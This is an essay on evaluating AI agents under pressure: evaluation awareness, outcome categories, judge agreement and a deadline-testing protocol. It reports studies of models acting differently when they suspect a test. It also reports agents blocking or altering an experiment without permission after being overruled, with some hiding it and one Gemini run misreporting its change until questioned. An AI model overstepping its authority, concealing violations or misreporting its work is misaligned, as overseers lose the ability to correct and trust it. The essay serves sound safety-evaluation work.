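The effect of pressure on an agent, unlike the effect of poison on a rat, depends on what the agent believes about its situation. An agent can overlook a deadline that appears only in a calendar entry, or misread a threat as a joke. Psychologists check for this by asking participants afterwards what they noticed, which is called a manipulation check. An agent tester can copy a finished run and, without changing the original, ask the copy how much time was left and what would have happened if the task had been late.

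It is harder to find out whether the agent believed the situation was real. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its tests for blackmail and similar misconduct, because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers removed passages about testing from models' reasoning, after which covert misbehaviour became more common.

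Newer models recognise tests more often, but they don't always mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures on two successive Claude models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned it unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A tester who only searched the models' reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was less suspicious.

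Recognition doesn't push behaviour in one direction. Four experiments added a sentence about testing to the prompt and compared the results:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, told models that their environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed (53% instead of 57%). The post calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.
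- *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. A note that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost every model.
- Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave harmful requests to 35 open models. On average the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader.
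- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant change when they told agents only that they were in an evaluation. Naming the evaluation's true purpose or a false one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions.

Nayan and colleagues also tried adding a sentence that said the situation was real, and compliance fell to 12.2%, slightly below the rate with a grader. Any hint that the request matters may make a model more careful, so if a sentence about testing changes compliance, the cause isn't necessarily that the model believes it is being tested. A fair comparison needs another prompt with an equally serious sentence that doesn't mention tests.

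An agent's behaviour seems to depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it suspects a test. In three sets of test scenarios, Google DeepMind sorted runs of its Gemini model by what the model wrote about its situation. Gemini behaved unethically less often when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took it for a puzzle or a role-play without real consequences. These are only correlations, but the experiment by Hsu and Arnesen suggests that beliefs about a test's purpose affect behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen also compared six models' decisions in evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and every model did worse in the evaluations. A test can therefore overstate the failure rate in real use as well as understate it.

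Developers publish less about how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour than about how often it occurs. In June 2026, Anthropic described the effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour as only modest. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company's own analysis of the later Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the system card gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed.

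All of this can change the shape of a failure curve, because extreme pressure is often less believable. In the example below, the agent recognises the test in a larger share of runs as pressure rises. The second-to-last column gives the measured failure rate if the agent takes it for a safety test and then never fails. The last column gives the rate if the agent takes it for a puzzle and then fails 90% of the time.

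| Level | Failure rate if the agent believes the situation | Runs in which it recognises a test | Measured, "safety test" | Measured, "puzzle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 28% | 55% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 16% | 88% |

In the "safety test" column, the agent seems to become safer under the strongest pressure, and its failure rate never reaches 50%. In the "puzzle" column, the threshold comes one level too early. Dropping the runs in which the agent recognised a test would recover the true curve only if those runs were otherwise like the rest. They probably aren't, since the least convincing stories would drop out first.

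Testers also cannot reliably identify such runs. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activations, and none was reliable. Their result is weak evidence about agents in particular, because the model almost never produced the symbol on two benchmarks of agent behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that separated test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models, but these signals barely correlated with what the models wrote about being tested.

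Suppressing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't stop it from behaving differently in tests either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained with other researchers' methods to write code differently in tests. After they suppressed every detected remark about testing, the gap in this behaviour between test-like and ordinary contexts was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

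*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* takes a more direct approach by changing the model's activations during the test so that it acts as it would in ordinary use. The paper demonstrates this on a model trained to behave differently in tests, so the method may work less well on models that developed the difference without being deliberately trained to. For most testers, the best available approach is to write believable scenarios, ask the model in copies of the runs what it thought the situation was, and measure how much adding a sentence about the test's purpose changes the failure rate.

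### More outcomes than pass and fail

An agent under pressure can refuse and explain why, ask a superior for an exception, silently abandon the task, break the rule openly, or break it and hide the violation. A yes-or-no score merges the first three outcomes into "no violation" and the last two into "violation". But an abandoned task can cause harm if nobody learns it is unfinished, and a hidden violation is worse than an open one because nobody knows to repair the damage.

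Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, counted open and hidden violations separately. In their simulation, an agent at an AI company has objected to a planned experiment, and the project lead has decided to go ahead. Some agents blocked or altered the experiment without permission. Each of 12 models had 20 runs, and these four show the range:

| Model | Intervened without permission | Told the team | Hid it |
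|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The totals for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 95% and 65%, differ only in degree, but the last column shows a difference in kind. Zero in 20 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. Scoring should also account for timing, counting a violation as open only if the agent reports it before anyone asks. In one run, Gemini reported that the experiment had gone normally and admitted its change only after the project lead asked direct questions.

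If the outcomes have a natural order of severity, each boundary between them can have its own threshold:

P(outcome m or worse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − tₘ)))

Suppose k is 2, the threshold for any violation is 3, and the threshold for a hidden one is 4.5. At level 4, the agent breaks the rule in 88% of runs and hides the violation in 27% of all runs, so 61% of runs end in an open violation. The formula assumes that more pressure moves an agent along a single path from keeping the rule to hiding a violation. If agents hide violations mainly because they expect punishment, how often they hide them will depend on the kind of pressure, and fitting a separate curve for each outcome is safer.

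### When judges disagree about what counts as a failure

Finer categories are useful only if judges can apply them consistently. Kim's *The affective thermodynamic relationship* (*Communications AI & Computing*, 2026), a study of more than 9,000 responses summarised in *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, serves as a warning. Kim gave models from three families 60 dilemmas, such as whether to protect someone's privacy when disclosure might prevent harm, at five levels of conflict. Responses classed as "collapsed", for instance, retreated into generic safety language instead of weighing the competing values.

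The stable curve plots collapse against the randomness of the model's output, not against the five levels of conflict, so it does not show how failure changes with pressure. Kim expressed this randomness in two related ways, as variance in sampling and as entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next word. The curve's slope was statistically indistinguishable across the three model families, and the fit was close (adjusted R² of 0.93 to 0.94).

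The human judgments were far less stable. Kappa for the three raters, who judged 1,500 responses, was close to zero. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

With pₒ = 0.57 and κ = 0.045, pₑ is about 0.55, so the raters agreed only about two percentage points more often than they would have by guessing randomly at the same overall rates.

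A curve can be smooth even when judgments are this poor. If a judge recognises a share s of true failures and wrongly flags a share f of sound responses, the measured failure rate is f + (s − f)P, where P is the true rate. With s = 0.55 and f = 0.45, a true rise from 10% to 90% appears as a rise from 46% to 54%. Over thousands of responses, the random errors average out and leave a flatter but regular curve. Raters could also produce a regular curve by reacting to something else that increases with randomness, such as vague wording. Kim also estimated the collapse rates using a calibration between entropy and variance, which may account for some of the regularity. To Kim's credit, the post reports the disagreement prominently and lists results that would undermine the curve, such as its disappearance once the analysis allows for differences between dilemmas.

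Judges agree much more when the categories are concrete. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had judges decide whether a model resisted or complied with an instruction that tried to steer its answer. Kappa was 0.90 for instructions to suppress its reasoning. For 47 responses that they classed as resistance, the judges also decided whether the model had overridden the instruction or had objected and then complied. Kappa was 0.81, and the judges were unanimous on 36 responses.

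Most testers use language models as judges because people are expensive, and the choice of judge can change the result. Nayan and colleagues made 140 comparisons between framings of harmful requests. Scoring the replies by keyword search produced one significant effect, and scoring them with a language model produced 21. In *VEILED-SH* (2026), which tests replies to indirect expressions of self-harm, three automated judges scored the same replies. The resulting rates of full success differed by 0.5 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the system and the type of user. The paper notes that agreement among automated judges does not establish agreement with people.

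Where possible, a tester should use software to check what the agent did, for example whether an unapproved payment left the account. Judges can then answer a narrower question, such as whether the agent reported the payment. People should check a sample of the judges' decisions from every pressure level, because a judge that misses more violations at high pressure will make the agent seem to withstand pressure better than it does.

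### Keeping the scale the same from one test to the next

A scale needs a fixed number of turns as well as fixed levels of pressure. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking a rule on each turn, it will break the rule at least once in 18% of 10-turn runs and 64% of 50-turn runs, so two testers who use identical messages but different turn limits would report very different thresholds. The order of events must also stay the same, since an agent that learns the rule after the threat may treat the rule differently from one that learns it first.

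Testers have to replace scenarios that are outdated or have leaked, so when a new model fails less often on the new set, the model may be better or the scenarios may be easier. Exam boards solve this with anchor items, questions that appear in both the old and the new version. Suppose the anchors all have difficulty 0, and a new agent keeps the rule in 73% of them. In the Rasch model, its resistance is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. If the same agent fails half the time in a new scenario, that scenario's difficulty must also be about 1 on the old scale.

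Anchors work only if they mean the same thing to every version of the model. The added sentence in peralice's experiment barely affected Claude Fable 5.1 but sharply reduced cheating in Fable 5.2, so a scenario that looks like a test would make a poor anchor between the two. Training can also spoil anchors. Donnelly and colleagues cite work suggesting that models that learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely in them without mentioning a test. Narrow test sets are most vulnerable to this. Anthropic noted, for example, that its blackmail suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios.

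One safeguard is to keep two sets of anchors, one public and one private. If a new model's resistance rises by 2 units on the public anchors and by 0.2 on the private ones, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the public scenarios. Running a private scenario through a developer's servers risks exposing it each time, so the private set will need replacing too.

### A protocol for one kind of pressure

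The following plan measures how the invoice agent responds to deadlines. Other kinds of pressure would each need their own version.

1. **Write the situations.** Prepare 100 different stories in which an agent must wait four hours for approval before it makes a payment. Use a further 20 stories for a pilot to adjust the levels, then discard them so that the main test does not reuse the data that shaped it.
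2. **Set the levels.** Use no deadline, then 128 days, 32 days, 8 days, 2 days and 12 hours. Each deadline is a quarter of the one before, except that no deadline has no place on this scale and measures the baseline failure rate directly. Approval fits within even the shortest deadline, so a blocked route never adds to the time pressure.
3. **Start every run afresh.** Write two wordings of each level and run each story twice with each wording. That makes 400 runs per level and 2,400 in all. Give every run the same turn limit.
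4. **Run the controls.** Fill the runs without a deadline with neutral messages of the same number and length. Remove the approval rule in 50 extra runs, to confirm that the agent is able and willing to make the payment. To study build-up over a long run, add neutral, rising and constantly high schedules and compare them at the same round.
5. **Check reception.** Copy a quarter of the runs when they end. Ask each copy how long it had, what would have happened if the payment had been late, whether it thought the situation was real and, if not, what it thought the purpose was.
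6. **Score the outcomes.** Let software check for unapproved payments. Have a judge sort the runs into the categories below, and have two people independently score 200 of them, spread over all levels.
7. **Calculate the uncertainty.** Resample whole stories, not single runs, because runs of one story resemble each other. *VEILED-SH* does the same with its source cases.

The plan uses many stories with few runs of each to keep the error small. If the failure rates of individual stories average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error at a level is about 3.6 points with 100 stories and four runs each, but 5.1 points with 40 stories and ten runs each. If a level produces no violations in 400 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.75% only if the runs are independent. If each story either always causes a violation or never does, 400 runs of 100 stories count as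 only 100 independent observations, and the limit is 3%.

The published result should give the share of each outcome at each level, the spread between wordings, the agreement between the two people, the copies' answers about the situation, and the exact version of the model and its tools. It should name the step at which the failure rate passes 50%, or state that it never did. A slope needs a unit, here the change in log odds for each quartering of the deadline. The main table might look like this:

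| Time left | Waited for approval | Asked for an exception | Gave up | Open violation | Hidden violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 97% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 128 days | 96% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 days | 94% | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 8 days | 85% | 8% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 days | 58% | 15% | 3% | 14% | 10% |
| 12 hours | 30% | 10% | 4% | 11% | 45% |

This agent's failure rate passes 50% between two days and 12 hours. Over the same step, open violations fall from 14% to 11% while hidden ones rise from 10% to 45%, so an operator who relied on the agent's own reports would see fewer violations while the total more than doubled.
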